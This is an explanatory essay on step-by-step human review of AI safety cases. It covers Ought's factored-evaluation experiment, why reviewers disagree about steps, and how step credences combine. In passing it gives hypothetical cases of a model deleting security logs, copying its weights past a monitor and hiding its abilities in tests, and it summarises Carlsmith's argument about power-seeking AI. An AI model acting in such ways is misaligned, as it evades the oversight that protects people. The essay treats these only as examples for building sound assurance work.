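At depth 0 the reviewers were guessing. Their median credence was 50% for both true and false claims. When Ought made them choose between true and false, they got 20 of the 51 claims right, which is a little worse than a coin toss but could be due to chance. This was a useful check because it showed that reviewers couldn't tell which claims were true from the experts' wording alone.

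At depths 1 and 2, accuracy was better than chance across a range of settings. Ought was most concerned about accepting false claims, so for each depth it looked for the setting that let through the most true claims while keeping precision above 80%. Precision is the share of accepted arguments whose top claims are true.

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 72nd | 30th | 1st |
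| Threshold | 59% | 69% | 23% |
| True claims accepted | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| True claims rejected | 23 | 16 | 14 |
| False claims accepted | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| False claims rejected | 26 | 24 | 24 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The columns for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51 claims, so for those depths Ought seems to have included the two arguments it had said it would leave out. Including them makes little difference.

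The depth-0 column shows the risk of choosing settings after seeing the results. Reviewers who knew nothing about the film review achieved perfect precision, because Ought could pick a setting under which only two claims passed and both happened to be true. The depth-1 and depth-2 figures rest on more accepted claims and probably reflect some real ability to tell true claims from false ones. But Ought found those settings by the same kind of search, so the figures are likely somewhat too high.

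Depth 2 had one fewer false acceptance and one more true acceptance than depth 1. Ought says the results don't show whether the two depths differ significantly. Moreover, reviewers of the top step at depth 2 could see up to 400 characters of subclaims, twice as much supporting text as depth-1 reviewers had, although some of it was standard wording that carried no information.

A depth-1 argument has only one step, so its reviewers saw the whole argument, though they never saw the film review. Their results suggest that people can sometimes judge a short argument about a text they haven't read. To learn whether splitting a longer argument among several people adds anything, we have to compare depths 1 and 2, which differed by one claim in each direction. Ought doesn't report a group that saw an entire depth-2 tree, so we can't tell from the experiment whether step reviewers do better or worse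 than a reviewer who sees the whole case.

Some evidence at depth 2 suggests that the method works as its supporters hope, with reviewers rejecting false arguments because of particular bad steps. Ought calculated the 25th percentile of reviewers' credences for each step. This figure was below 25% for at least one step in nine of the 25 trees for false claims, but in only one of the 24 trees for true claims. A step that roughly a quarter or more of its reviewers gave a credence under 25% was therefore a good sign that the top claim was false, though the other sixteen trees for false claims had no such step.

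### How much people disagreed

The credences for a single step often spread across much of the scale, with some people nearly sure of a conclusion that others thought unlikely. The researchers had expected occasional mistakes that having several reviewers per step would smooth out. On average, people gave higher credences to true claims than to false ones. But Ought reports that the reviewers leaned towards belief, with an average credence above 50% for most steps, including many whose conclusions the experts thought were false.

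There were some true claims that nearly all the reviewers gave a high credence, but no false claims that nearly all of them rejected. The experts also thought their false claims were more obviously false than the reviewers did, which isn't surprising, since the experts had read the film review and knew what the argument left out. If Ought had averaged the credences for each step, more false claims would therefore have passed.

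Because credences varied so much, small changes to the settings had large effects. The table below shows the results for the same depth-2 judgments under five settings. Ought gives the counts in the top row. The counts in the other rows follow from the precision, recall (the share of true claims accepted) and accuracy that Ought reports, except in the row for the 25th percentile and a 25% threshold, where they follow from the number of trees with a step below 25%.

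| Percentile | Threshold | True claims accepted (of 24) | False claims accepted (of 25) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23% | 10 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 1st | 29% | 9 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 25th | 25% | 23 | 16 | 0.59 |
| 25th | 50% | 12 | 8 | 0.60 |
| 50th | 75% | 6 | 4 | 0.60 |

Fewer true claims and more false claims pass when the median credence in every step has to exceed 75% than when the lowest credence has to exceed about 29%. The median rule might still seem strict to a coordinator, since most of the reviewers have to be fairly confident in every step. With the 25th percentile, raising the threshold from 25% to 50% roughly halves the numbers of both true and false claims that pass, so precision hardly changes.

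The 1st percentile may have succeeded because, when a step had a flaw, often only one or two of its reviewers noticed, and taking the mean or median hid what they had noticed. If so, a coordinator has reason to listen to the sceptical reviewer. But Ought searched through many settings and found that few gave both high precision and high accuracy. With only 49 arguments, the best combination may have done well partly by luck. Ought had chosen a threshold in advance, based on earlier work, but dropped it because the design had changed too much. A coordinator has to choose the settings before knowing which claims are true, and this experiment offers little help with that choice.

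### False claims that passed

To find out why reviewers went wrong, the researchers examined the errors under one setting, the 25th percentile with a threshold of 50%. They count nine false acceptances, but the precision and accuracy they report for this setting both imply eight. Nine would give a precision of 0.57 instead of 0.60. Their list of causes covers nine numbered trees, so the discrepancy probably comes from a calculation error.

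| Cause | Arguments affected |
|---|---|
| Reviewers overlooked that key evidence was missing | 8 |
| A single step was too complex | 8 |
| The evidence was ambiguous or figurative | 3 |
| The top claim wasn't necessarily false | 3 |
| The rebuttals were poorly chosen | 2 |

Most of the arguments appear under more than one cause. In seven of the nine, reviewers overlooked missing evidence in a step that was also too complex, and one argument had all five problems. Fixing only the most common cause would therefore not necessarily have prevented all eight false acceptances listed under it. If the top claim wasn't clearly false in three of the nine, the reviewers may not have been wrong to accept those.

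Ought describes simplified versions of two of the arguments in detail. The top claim of one is that "the film features a group of high-school activists". The film is a thriller about an anarchist cell, and the supporting quotations describe the cell's members as "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film as one about "slumming brats". Someone who sees only these phrases could easily picture teenagers, but the critic meant immature adults in their twenties.

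Ought says that in cases like this one, the claim's probability is above 0.6 given only the quotation, but below 0.1 given the full text of the film review. A reviewer who has read only the quotation and writes 60% has therefore given a sensible answer to the question on the sheet.

The rebuttal was supposed to supply the missing context, but this is hard to do with a short quotation. The critic describes a man in the film as a former aid worker who trained at Stanford, in a sentence of under 200 characters. Someone who saw only that sentence wouldn't know that he is one of the activists, which the critic explains several paragraphs earlier, and could suppose that he was the one adult among the teenagers. According to Ought, a 300-character quotation would sometimes have been enough, but in other cases the relevant context was spread across the whole film review.

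In the other argument, the missing evidence should have been noticeable from the sheet itself. The top claim was that the critic was glad that a film's political statement had reached audiences around the world even though China had banned the film. The reviewers of the top step had to assume four subclaims:

1. The critic emphasises the film's political statements about how to interpret Chinese history.
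2. The critic emphasises the film's criticism of Chinese Communism.
3. The critic describes the politically charged reception of the film.
4. The critic is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

All four subclaims could be true and the top claim false, even though together they sound like strong support. The fourth subclaim is about the film, while the top claim is about the political statement in it. Someone can be glad that a newspaper sells well without caring for its editorials. A reviewer didn't need to read the film review to notice this gap. In fact, the critic was excited that people could see the film's artistic treatment of history.

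The person writing the rebuttal could do little about it, because they could only quote the film review, and no quotation would show that the four subclaims left a gap in the argument. A sentence in their own words would have been enough: "None of this shows that the critic was glad about the political statement in particular." Ought recommends letting rebuttals contain claims and explanations as well as quotations. It also recommends making each step simpler, training the reviewers better, and having several people check the top claims before anyone builds a tree. It had not tried any of these changes and says it can't be confident that they would work.

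Written rebuttals and better training could plausibly help reviewers spot the gap in the argument about the banned film. Training would help much less with the claim about high-school activists, because the reviewers lacked the information that would have changed their minds. Someone who has read the full text has to notice that problem and add the missing context to the sheet.

### True claims that failed

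Under the same setting, twelve of the 24 true claims were wrongly rejected. Ought again gives overlapping causes. In six cases the evidence was ambiguous or indirect, and in five it was unclear whether the top claim was true. Three trees didn't give clear enough evidence, three contained vague or poorly defined claims, and three contained subclaims that were more specific than necessary. Ought gives no cause for one of the twelve rejections.

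Indirect evidence is difficult because the support may come from the overall effect of a passage. Ought quotes a critic's paragraph about a film in which a woman puts up with one unpleasant person after another until she snaps. The critic describes several of these people, such as a stranger in a bar who gives away the plot of the novel she is reading. Hardly any single sentence is about whether the film is good, but the paragraph as a whole is favourable. An author will struggle to prove that with a few short quotations. Even the whole paragraph might not show what the critic thinks overall, because the next one is about the film's missed opportunities. Ought expects that larger trees would help with such cases, since the author could add subclaims about each part of the passage.

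Ought says that mistakes by the expert who built the argument contributed substantially to the failure in eight of the twelve cases. It counts these cases as errors because the top claim was true. But reviewers are often right to reject a bad argument for a true claim. For example, if the quotations don't support the subclaim, the step is invalid even if the subclaim is true. So the count of false rejections makes the reviewers look worse at judging validity than they were.

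A false claim might also fail because a reviewer misread a valid step, and this would count as a success. Ought compared the final verdict with the expert's opinion about the top claim, and had no independent judgement of whether each step was valid. The experts did state credences for the subclaims, but those don't tell us whether the quotations support them. We therefore know how often the method gave the right answer in this experiment, but not how often it did so for the right reason.

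This distinction matters to a developer, who can rewrite and resubmit a safety case that fails because a premise is vague or a piece of evidence doesn't support the claim above it. Even a false rejection rate of 12 out of 24 may be acceptable if most of the rejected arguments needed more work anyway. The experiment had no second round in which experts repaired their arguments, so we don't know how many of the 12 would then have passed.

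### How far the results apply

The experts chose claims that suited the experiment. Each expert wrote both the top claim and the tree beneath it, and Ought had asked for claims that a depth-2 tree could support well. The experts worked at Ought and knew what the experiment was for, which may have biased them. The claims also had to be close to the text, because a small tree can't support a conclusion that requires many inferences. Ought says it doesn't believe the results apply to a broad set of claims. A developer can't choose its top claim this way, because the decision it faces determines the claim, however hard it is to argue for. The DeepMind argument about scheming has about fourteen steps, compared with one to five in Ought's experiment.

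The experts may also have been better at arguing for true claims than for false ones, a possibility Ought raises for untrained experts in particular. If the arguments for false claims were clumsier, reviewers could have rejected them for that reason, and the method would do less well against a skilled author. The experiment didn't measure how hard it was to spot the flaws in the false arguments. The experts did argue for claims they knew to be false, but a company with a product to release would have far more time and a stronger motive to make such arguments convincing.

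The reviewers weren't always as isolated as Ought intended. Ought had a limited pool of people, and many of them judged more than one step of the same tree. It tried to avoid this when scheduling, asked people whether they had seen something relevant, and excluded their judgments if they said yes. Nobody saw both the depth-1 and depth-2 versions of an argument. These precautions depend partly on people noticing that earlier steps have influenced them, and they may not notice.

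The number of reviewers per step also varied, though every step in the main analysis had at least four judgments. Ought lists this as a flaw but doesn't discuss how it affected the verdicts. The effect could be considerable with the 1st percentile, the rule that performed best. A step with ten reviewers is more likely to get one very low credence than a step with four, so it faces a harsher test. A future experiment could fix the number of reviewers in advance or use a rule less sensitive to it.

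Ought also changed the instructions slightly during the experiment in response to participants' feedback, but it doesn't think this meaningfully affected the results. It believes the wide disagreement was partly due to an unclear task and suggests starting with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic. If so, clearer instructions would reduce the disagreement. But people with little context may also differ about how much support is enough, in which case clearer instructions would help less.

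### What happened next

The researchers wanted to show that accuracy improves with deeper trees, and eventually to test arguments about whole collections of books. They don't seem to have done either. Ought later said it had finished these experiments at the end of 2019, before it published the results, and had moved on to Elicit, then a tool for making forecasts.

Evans (2020) announced the results in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The only comment came later, from Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment there. He found the results inconclusive, said he couldn't find any further updates, and asked what had happened and what it implied for proposals that rely on factored cognition. He received no reply on the post.

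No later experiment appears to have used this design, in which separate people each judge one step and a rule combines their credences. In related work, *ART* (Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) arranges arguments for and against a claim in a tree, but it uses language models rather than people. Studies of debate have also continued, and the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* reports that debate can make a supervisor more accurate. In most of these debates, though, the judge reads the whole exchange, so the studies don't show how well people do when they see only one step.

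## Why reviewers disagree about whether a step is valid

In the Ought experiment, people who read the same step often gave credences near opposite ends of the scale. A coordinator who gets 30% from one reviewer and 90% from another has to find out why before deciding what to do. If the two read a word differently, the coordinator can rewrite the step. If one noticed a flaw that the other missed, the lower figure is probably more accurate, and averaging the two would be a mistake. Both may also have reasoned well, in which case more careful reviewing won't make them agree.

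### An ambiguous claim

Suppose a step has the premise "a member of staff reviews every action the model takes" and the conclusion "the model can't delete the security logs without anyone noticing". The step is strong if "reviews" means that someone approves each action beforehand, but weak if it means that someone reads the logs on Friday, because the model could have deleted them by then. Two reviewers who agree about everything else could write 95% and 20% because they read "reviews" differently, and each may be unaware of the other reading.

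### Different background beliefs

McCardel, Holloway and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Coherent View of Evidence in Safety Assurance*, discuss a rock lying on the floor beyond a broken window. Most people would take the rock as evidence that a rock broke the window, but someone who believes the rock was in that exact position before the window broke would not. Both accept that there is a rock on the floor, and both are being sensible, but they disagree about where the rock was before the window broke, which the argument doesn't mention.

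To find such beliefs, McCardel and colleagues tell the author to imagine a smart, generally well-informed opponent who accepts the premise and denies the conclusion. The author asks what else this opponent might believe, and adds their own belief as a premise wherever the two disagree. In the window example, the first round adds "the rock was not in that exact position before the window broke", and the second adds "nothing else nearby would have broken the window if someone had launched it". The conclusion still isn't certain, since someone could have broken the window with another object and taken it away. The author could remove this doubt by adding "if all of this is true, then a rock broke the window", but that premise claims too much. McCardel and colleagues recommend stopping before that premise and writing "therefore, likely" before the conclusion.

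Reviewers can disagree in the same way about the step from "the model failed all twenty hacking tasks" to "the model can't do any of them". One reviewer thinks testers nearly always bring out a model's full ability, while another has seen models do far better after a small change to the instructions. If the author adds the premise that the testers brought out this model's full ability, both reviewers may put the chance that the step is valid at 95%. The question they disagreed about is then left to whoever reviews the evidence for that premise.

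McCardel and colleagues admit that there is no precise way to identify the relevant background beliefs, so some will always be missing from the sheet, and step reviewers will fill the gaps with their own.

### Different standards of "enough" support

Suppose testers try 300 times to copy a model's weights past a monitor, and the monitor catches every attempt. The developer concludes that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of such attempts. A monitor that missed exactly 1% would still catch 300 in a row about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Two statisticians can agree on this calculation and on the realism of the tests, yet disagree about whether the conclusion follows, because one considers 5% small enough and the other wants that probability below 1%, which would take about 460 attempts without a miss.

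Holloway and Wasson give a purer example in their *Primer*. They ask the reader to change the numbers in their story about Jeremiah, so that he picks a number from 1 to 20. If every number is equally likely, the probability that he picked one below 20 is 95%, and the probability that it was below 19 is 90%. They ask whether either probability is "beyond a reasonable doubt" but don't answer. They say legal systems have almost universally refused to put a number on the phrase, partly because such questions are hard.

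Their method is exact about wording but much less exact about support. They give objective criteria for deciding whether a premise is believable, but say they can describe relevance only in general terms. To decide whether the argument gives the required confidence, they rely on "argumentation judgment", a term they coin by analogy with engineering judgment. They consider concrete general guidelines for it well beyond the scope of an introduction. One of their exercises gives the grade averages of two third-year chemical engineering students, 3.76 for Linda and 3.60 for Joe, and asks whether Linda is the better student beyond a reasonable doubt. They answer that the difference is too small, but don't say how large it would have to be, and it's hard to see how anyone could set that threshold.

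If a coordinator asks reviewers for a percentage instead of a yes or no, the reviewers have less say in what counts as enough, because whoever sets the threshold decides that. But some reviewers will probably still give a lower figure when they know that a mistake would be dangerous.

### Different use of the credence scale

Suppose a company tested its emergency shut-off every month last year, it worked all twelve times, and the company concludes that it will work next month. Two reviewers would be equally surprised if it failed, but one writes down an 85% chance that it will work and the other writes 98%. If the threshold for accepting the step is 95%, the first reviewer is counted as voting against it and the second as voting for it.

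Words for probability leave more room for disagreement than numbers do. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* cites research in which people translated verbal expressions into numbers. For the word "possible", the middle half of the answers covered a range as wide as 43 percentage points. The paper also describes how, before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the American joint chiefs of staff thought the plan had roughly a 30% chance of success and told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". The general who wrote the report had expected people to read this as "not too good", but Kennedy allegedly thought it meant that success was more likely than that.

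McCardel and colleagues nevertheless prefer words such as "likely" and "very likely", and advise readers to doubt any precise figure for the strength of evidence. They are right that nobody can calculate whether a step like the one about stealth tests should get 80% or 85%. But a coordinator who receives "likely" can't tell whether the reviewer meant 60% or 90%. A rough percentage seems better, as long as nobody treats the difference between 94% and 96% as important. That condition is awkward for any rule with a sharp threshold, because a difference that small can change the result.

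### Plain error

A good test of whether a disagreement comes from an error is whether a reviewer would change their mind as soon as someone pointed out the problem, without learning anything new about the company. For example, a step might argue that everyone on the night shift can open the file of weights, because they all have security clearance and only staff with clearance can open it. A reviewer who accepts this step has made a mistake, because staff may need more than clearance to open the file. They would presumably change their mind once someone pointed this out.

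*The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes mistakes that are harder to notice. The researchers asked people to judge sentences in which the reader has to supply a missing activity, such as "she began the book". The annotators disagreed because they had trouble imagining any scenario other than the one that came to mind. Usually only one answer was correct, so the researchers decided against treating the disagreement as useful information. A step reviewer who can't think of a way for the conclusion to be false will report a high credence for the same reason.

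### Evidence from judgements about single sentences

Language researchers have collected many human judgements about whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. They call this task natural language inference. It resembles a step reviewer's job, though the sentences are usually short and no decision depends on the answer.

In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) took examples from five popular datasets and asked people to mark on a scale how strongly each premise supported its hypothesis. The datasets' creators had reported high agreement, but Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that people disagreed about particular examples, and that very often this disagreement was not random noise. It persisted when they collected more ratings and when they varied how much context people saw.

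This result is discouraging for step review, because asking more people and showing them more of the case are a coordinator's two obvious responses to a split verdict. It is weaker evidence against adding context than against relying on more reviewers, though, because the raters were reading everyday sentences. A safety case contains definitions and facts that can completely change a sensible reader's answer, as the film reviews did in the Ought experiment.

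*Are Machines Better at Complex Reasoning?* (Sanyal, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) used longer premises and a simpler question, whether the premise supports the hypothesis or not. People judged 100 examples from each of ten datasets. On average, two people gave the same answer 68% of the time, compared with 50% if they had tossed coins. The table below shows three of the datasets. The accuracy score is macro-F1, which has a maximum of 1 and weights "support" and "not support" equally.

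| Dataset | Agreement between two people | Accuracy score for people |
|---|---|---|
| Entailer (explanations for a stated conclusion) | 82% | 0.91 |
| SocialIQA (everyday social situations) | 54% | 0.74 |
| Cosmos QA (commonsense questions about a passage) | 51% | 0.63 |

Sanyal and colleagues say that agreement is low on questions about commonsense scenarios, where even the support for a wrong hypothesis can be debatable. They describe both Entailer and SocialIQA as requiring simple deductions, but people agreed far more about Entailer. So readers can disagree even about simple reasoning if they have to supply part of it from their own ideas about how people behave.

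One of their examples has the premise that Brian De Palma is an American film director and screenwriter, and the hypothesis that he is award-winning. Film enthusiasts who know about his awards may say the hypothesis follows, while readers who use only what is on the page should say it doesn't. The instruction "judge only what is on the sheet" would settle this case. It helps less with an engineering step, because a security engineer can't judge one without using what they know about security. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues for detecting ambiguity in the sentences themselves, which a coordinator would want to do before sending out a sheet.

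### Two reviewers and three safety cases

The best available data on disagreement about real safety cases come from *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006). Holloway co-wrote it, as well as the *Primer* and the paper about the rock, so these three sources are not independent. Two of the taxonomy paper's authors separately read three industrial safety cases, highlighted any reasoning they thought was faulty, and noted why. They had a basic knowledge of fallacies and chose cases that people without specialist knowledge could follow.

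| Safety case | Pages | Flags by A | Flags by B | Distinct flags | Flagged by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe | 9 | 15 | 18 | 29 | 4 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 22 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Managing European air traffic as a single system | 2 | 10 | 8 | 14 | 4 |

For the two air-traffic cases, the page counts cover only the diagrams that the reviewers read. In the first case, all four shared flags were for "using the wrong reasons", meaning evidence that doesn't support the claim directly above it. For example, the author claimed there was sufficient evidence that the flight crews' training design was valid, and offered four premises. In three of them, the author said only that someone had specified parts of the training programme.

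Each reviewer also flagged two ambiguous passages in the first case, but they chose different passages. They agreed more on the third case, where A flagged two instances of misleading language and B flagged the same two plus four others. Ambiguity seems like it can be hard to spot even for someone looking for it, which makes it hard for a coordinator to remove in advance.

Most of these differences probably arose because one reviewer overlooked a problem that the other noticed. When the two compared notes, they withdrew only one flag in the tables, A's complaint that the waste-storage case argued from ignorance. They accepted the other 45 as fallacies, although most had been flagged by only one reviewer. However, they may have dropped other comments before counting, and because their own study was about how common fallacies are, they had some reason to accept each other's flags.

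When a reviewer doesn't comment on a passage in an ordinary review, they may have approved of it, missed a problem or got bored. Step reviewers must give an answer for every step they receive, which removes some of this uncertainty, but a reviewer who misses a flaw will still report a high credence that the step is valid.

### Estimating how many flaws nobody found

When two people search separately, the overlap between their lists gives some idea of how much both have missed. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. In the first safety case, A flagged 4 of the 18 flaws that B found, or 22%. If A found 22% of all the flaws, and A's total was 15, there must be about 68. In general, if A finds *a* flaws, B finds *b*, and *m* are on both lists, the estimated total is

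*N* = (*a* × *b*) / *m* = (15 × 18) / 4 = 67.5.

The reviewers found 29 problems between them, so about 39 would remain unfound. That is a lot for nine pages, but the estimate depends on how A recorded repeated problems. Of the 16 distinct flags for "using the wrong reasons", 15 concerned one inference that the argument used repeatedly. B flagged it every time, while A flagged it four times and then decided to ignore it. The table shows the estimate under other ways of counting these repeats.

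| How the repeated inference is counted | A | B | Both | Estimated total | Found | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the reviewers recorded it | 15 | 18 | 4 | 68 | 29 | 39 |
| As if A had flagged every repeat | 26 | 18 | 15 | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| As a single flaw | 12 | 4 | 1 | 48 | 15 | 33 |

The reviewers missed about two flaws or several dozen, depending on the counting rule. The last row uses the most sensible rule, but it relies on a single shared flaw. A second shared flaw would have halved the estimate to 24.

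Even with consistent notes, the formula assumes that the reviewers search independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. The estimate is too low if some flaws are so obvious that both reviewers find them, which makes the overlap large, and too high if the reviewers look for different kinds of flaw and so overlap little. The reviewers probably did look for different kinds of flaw here, since A knew more about logic than B and flagged three kinds of fallacy in the first case that B never mentioned. The formula can't be used for the waste-storage case, where there is no overlap, because it would require dividing by zero. For the third case it gives 20 flaws, six more than the reviewers found, but this estimate is again based on only four shared flags.

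Greenwell and colleagues used two reviewers to get a more complete list of flaws, and weren't trying to measure consistency or estimate the total number. A coordinator who wanted to estimate the total could decide in advance how to count flaws and have at least two people review every step. If the reviewers flagged few of the same flaws, that would still be a useful warning that more remain, even if the exact total meant little.

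### Twelve reviewers of one argument about AI risk

In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a report titled *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* He split his argument into six premises, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true:

1. **Timelines:** By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their strategic situation.
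2. **Incentives:** There will be strong incentives to build and use them.
3. **Alignment difficulty:** It will be much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
4. **High-impact failures:** Some will seek power in ways that cause at least a trillion dollars of damage.
5. **Disempowerment:** This will leave humanity permanently without power.
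6. **Catastrophe:** That outcome will be an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review a draft and published many of their responses in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, which includes a table of twelve reviewers' probabilities. The company Good Judgment later collected forecasts from 21 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Carlsmith (2023) compared their median forecasts with his own figures in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The table below shows some of the results in per cent.

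| Premise | Carlsmith | David Wallace | Anonymous software engineer | Daniel Kokotajlo | David Thorstad | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65 | 10 | 90 | 77 | 75 | 80 |
| Incentives | 80 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 20 | 90 |
| Alignment difficulty | 40 | 30 | 80 | 75 | 0.1 | 58 |
| High-impact failures | 65 | 95 | 10 | 90 | 30 | 25 |
| Disempowerment | 40 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 0.5 | 5 |
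| Catastrophe | 95 | – | 70 | 98 | 98 | 40 |
| **Overall** | 5 | 2 | 2 | 65 | 0.00002 | 1 |

Wallace and the anonymous engineer both gave 2% overall, but they disagree about nearly everything else. Wallace doubts that anyone will build such systems by 2070 and thinks major failures are very likely if they do. The engineer thinks almost the opposite. Someone who asked only for their overall estimates would have thought they agreed.

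The reviewers disagreed for several reasons. One superforecaster gave two forecasts because "strategic awareness" could be defined in two ways. Reviewers also had different background beliefs. Kokotajlo's median date for the systems in the first premise was 2030, whereas several others expected them much later. Carlsmith considers the last premise substantially a question of ethics, so more evidence about AI wouldn't necessarily resolve disagreements about it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, for example, gave it 50% and thought that the values of AI systems that escaped human correction might be better than human values.

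The probability scale also caused trouble. The first version of the superforecasters' data listed one person's answer to several questions as 0.01%. After reading that person's review, Carlsmith thought the entries should have been answers such as "less than .5%" or no answer.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares called the report clear, extensive and well-reasoned, but thought its 5% estimate of the risk was much too low and put his own at over 77%. A clearer report would therefore probably not have reduced the disagreement much. Carlsmith suspects that much of the disagreement is about how much weight to give various considerations, and less of it about which ones are relevant. People find weight harder to argue about, and assigning it is close to the judgement that Holloway and Wasson also left to the assessor.

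Unlike step reviewers, these reviewers could read the whole report and use everything they knew to judge how likely each premise was to be true. The subject is also far more speculative than most steps in a safety case, so their answers probably overstate how widely step reviewers would disagree. But they answered much the same question as step reviewers do, which is how likely a claim is if the claims before it are assumed to be true.

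### Rewriting or splitting the step

Rewriting the step is the right response to ambiguity. The coordinator can ask each reviewer to restate the step in their own words before giving a credence. If one writes that staff approve each action and another that staff read the logs, the coordinator can ask the safety case's author which is correct and issue a new sheet. Rewriting can also help when reviewers have different background beliefs, as in the hacking tasks example, but there it turns a disagreement about the step into one about a premise. That may be useful if someone else has evidence about the premise, but not if the new premise is as vague as "the tests were good enough".

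Splitting a step into smaller ones helps when each reviewer is worried about a different inference within it, and it makes plain errors less likely. It does little to resolve disagreements that arise because reviewers have different standards or use the scale differently. It may make those differences matter more, since reviewers have to apply their standards and the scale to more steps.

Another objection to splitting is the multiple-stage fallacy. People may be reluctant to give very high probabilities, or may not fully assume that the earlier premises are true, so the product of many stages comes out too low. Kokotajlo and Soares both raised this concern. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to about 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%, which may also include routes to catastrophe that the six premises don't cover. In a reply published with *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking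 AI*, Carlsmith accepts that there is a problem, but argues that leaving a claim whole can hide how many things have to be true together. The fallacy would make AI look safer in his argument, but would make a system look more dangerous in a safety case, where the conclusion is that the system is safe. That's usually the less harmful mistake, but it could lead reviewers to reject a sound safety case.

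### Training reviewers or adding more of them

Training should reduce plain errors and differences in how people use the scale. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes a large forecasting study that gave participants a training module on probabilistic reasoning and avoiding biases. The project beat the official control group by 60% in its first year and 78% in its second, though training was only one of the things it did differently. Unlike forecasters, step reviewers usually don't find out whether they were right, so a coordinator would have to train them on steps with known answers, such as arguments with planted fallacies.

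Greenwell and colleagues planned something similar. They compiled a list of 33 fallacies that occur in safety arguments and intended to test whether it made students and professional engineers better at spotting bad arguments. A list like this could help reviewers notice problems they would otherwise miss, but it could also make them all look for the same 33 things. Reviewers can't learn from training whether a model is hiding its abilities, and a trainer who tries to settle such questions may just be passing on their own beliefs.

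Adding reviewers makes it more likely that someone notices an error. It also shows more clearly how opinion is divided, but it doesn't remove any of the five causes of disagreement. If a step has two possible readings, twenty reviewers will show more accurately how people split between them, but the coordinator will still have to decide which one the author meant.

### Discussion and adjudication

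Discussion works best after each reviewer has written down a credence and the reasons for it. Reviewers can then point out errors, explain which meaning they had in mind, or mention facts that the others didn't know. After this kind of discussion, Greenwell's two reviewers accepted nearly all of each other's flags. According to AI Impacts, teams of ordinary forecasters in the Good Judgment Project beat the "wisdom of the crowd" by about 10%. This modest gain was in accuracy on questions that later had answers, so it doesn't show that discussion makes people agree about inferences.

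Discussion may change little when people have different background beliefs or weigh the evidence differently. Good Judgment first collected forecasts on Carlsmith's premises from people working alone, then let them question each other as a team and revise their numbers. Carlsmith read their written arguments but didn't change his mind much. He compares himself with experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, who still disagreed significantly with superforecasters after arguing with them. A participant in that tournament replied that their group had barely argued, so the tournament may have been a poor test of whether discussion changes minds.

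Discussion also makes reviewers' judgments less independent. If five reviewers all write 80% after listening to one confident colleague, the coordinator may have little more than that colleague's opinion, rather than five separate ones. The coordinator can then no longer use the overlap between their lists of flaws to estimate how many flaws they missed. A reviewer who is alone in having a doubt is the most likely to give way, and in the Ought experiment the best-performing rule gave such a person the most weight. The coordinator should therefore keep the original credences and record the revised ones separately. Limiting the discussion to people who have the same sheet avoids revealing other parts of the case.

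An adjudicator, who reads the reviewers' reasons and then decides, is most useful for questions that someone has the authority to settle. They can ask the author for a definition or ask the decision-maker whether 95% confidence is enough. They can also correct a clear error. But if the reviewers disagree about whether testers usually bring out a model's full ability, the adjudicator only adds one more opinion. Their ruling produces a verdict without making the step any more certain, so the dissenting credence and its reasons should stay on the record. An adjudicator who has read the whole case and works for the developer also brings back the bias that step review was meant to reduce.

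## Combining the verdicts, and what an acceptance is worth

Suppose a safety case has fourteen steps, all of them necessary, and after review the coordinator's credence in each is 96%. The required confidence was 95%, so every step passes. How sure anyone should be of the whole argument depends on how the fourteen figures combine, and it may be less than 95%.

### Weakest link, product and sum of doubts

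Under the weakest-link rule the case passes, because no step fell below the threshold. It would also have passed if every credence had been 100%, so the coordinator cannot tell from the decision that a little doubt remains about fourteen steps.

The product rule keeps that information by multiplying the credences:

confidence = *c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₙ

Multiplying fourteen credences of 96% gives 0.96¹⁴ ≈ 56%. This is correct if the steps fail independently, or if each credence assumes that all the steps beneath it hold. Step reviewers assume the premises of their own step, but they can't allow for a problem it shares with steps they haven't seen.

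The sum-of-doubts rule avoids this difficulty. The doubt about a step is 1 minus its credence, and the chance that at least one step fails can't be more than all the doubts added together. So

confidence ≥ 1 − [(1 − *c*₁) + (1 − *c*₂) + … + (1 − *c*ₙ)]

Fourteen doubts of 4% add up to 56%, which leaves a confidence of at least 44%. Barrett, Fox and colleagues list independence among the assumptions of both rules, but this lower bound holds whether or not the doubts are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) say the same in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*. They developed Assurance 2.0, the approach to safety cases that Barrett, Fox and colleagues apply to AI.

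The table shows what happens as a case gets longer. To one decimal place, the last column is the same under both rules.

| Necessary steps | Product, if each credence is 96% | Sum of doubts, if each credence is 96% | Credence needed in each step for 95% overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 75% | at least 72% | 99.3% |
| 14 | 56% | at least 44% | 99.6% |
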